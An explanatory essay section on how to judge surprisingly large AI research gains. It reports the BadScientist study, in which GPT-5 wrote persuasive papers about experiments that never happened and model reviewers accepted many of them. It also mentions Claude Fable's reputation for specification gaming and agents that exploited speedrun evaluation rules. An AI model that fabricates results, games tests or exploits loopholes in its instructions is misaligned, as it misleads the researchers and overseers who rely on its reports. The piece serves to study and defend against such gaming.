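### Oversized gains and model reviewers

Model reviewers can't be relied on to question a large gain, and may even favor a paper because of it. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, using different strategies to make them persuasive. Three older OpenAI models reviewed the papers. The researchers set a strict acceptance threshold, at which the panel would accept real conference papers at about the conference's own rate of 31.7%, and a slightly more lenient one.

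| Strategy | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary gains over the best baseline | 67.0% | 82.0% |
| Polished statistics, such as precise p-values and error bars | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| Polished writing and layout | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to favour the new method | 32.0% | 49.0% |
| All of these together | 52.0% | 69.0% |

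The headline figure of 82% depends on a one-point difference in the reviewers' total score. Three reviewers each gave a whole number, and the panel's score was their average. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 6.667 lowers the required total from 21 to 20, which raises the figure from 67% to 82%. Even 67% is about twice the conference's acceptance rate for real papers.

At least one of the three reviewers raised an integrity concern in 39.5% of the papers with extraordinary gains. When the model o3 raised one, it still gave the paper a score high enough for acceptance a third of the time. The model o4-mini did so every time, but its low rate of concerns suggests that there were only about four such cases.

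In a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, asking for an integrity check raised the share that drew a concern from 57.3% to 86.0%, but it also raised acceptance at the strict threshold from 28% to 44%. When used as detectors, o3 flagged 81.6% of the fabricated papers and 44.9% of the real ones, while GPT-4.1 flagged no papers of either kind.

These reviewer models are now old, and they could not run code or search the literature. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test fabricated papers with modest gains and no other strategy, so it's unclear how much of the 67% was due to the size of the gains. Still, Nguyen and Bagci found that more recent models barely lowered their scores for papers with contradictory numbers, so a newer model's approval isn't much reassurance about a surprising result.

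### Real results that look implausible

A serious objection to checks of this kind is that many genuine results looked implausible when they came out, because AI has improved so fast. Vendrow and colleagues note that the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.2% when the benchmark appeared, and that models had passed 90% by early 2025. A checker who treated any jump well beyond past records as suspect would have raised many false alarms.

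*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports GPU kernel speed-ups of 125 to 280 times on very short inputs. A rule of dismissing every speed-up above 50 times, which would have been tempting after the Sakana AI case, would have excluded these results. Early runs in the same project had shown speed-ups of more than 1,000 times, but the researchers rejected those as false after tracing them to a test program that reused its input data.

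To support the figures they kept, they printed the running times and the readings of a profiler, a tool that measures what a program does on the chip. The fastest kernel took 0.005 ms, most of it spent starting the program. A speed-up of 280 times implies that the reference took about 1.4 ms to process a single token, so the speed-up comes from a very slow reference as well as a fast kernel. The profiler readings are good evidence that the kernel ran, but checking that its output was right takes a separate test on fresh inputs.

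Repeated measurement settled another case, this one in the CIFAR speedrun, where competitors try to train a small image classifier to a set accuracy in the shortest time. In July 2026, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable had set a new record. Earlier models had mostly made marginal changes, such as shortening the training schedule, so their results were a poor guide to what Fable could do. The testers ran each solution 200 times, which reduces the noise in the average to about 7% of the spread between runs, so one lucky run can't produce a record. The same post describes Fable as a leader in exploiting loopholes in its instructions, so the model's reputation couldn't have settled whether the record was real.

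A threshold based on measured noise avoids penalising progress. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Under its August 2026 rules, a program that the agents can't change accepts a result only if the average loss over eight runs is below 3.27859. The company chose this margin so that a result would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.0013 between runs. The rules set no limit on how far an agent may beat the old record.

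The company fixed the number of runs because earlier agents had exploited the freedom to choose it. But an agent can still submit many candidates. If it tries 100 that are each exactly at the target, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 10%, so a reader also needs to know how many it tried.
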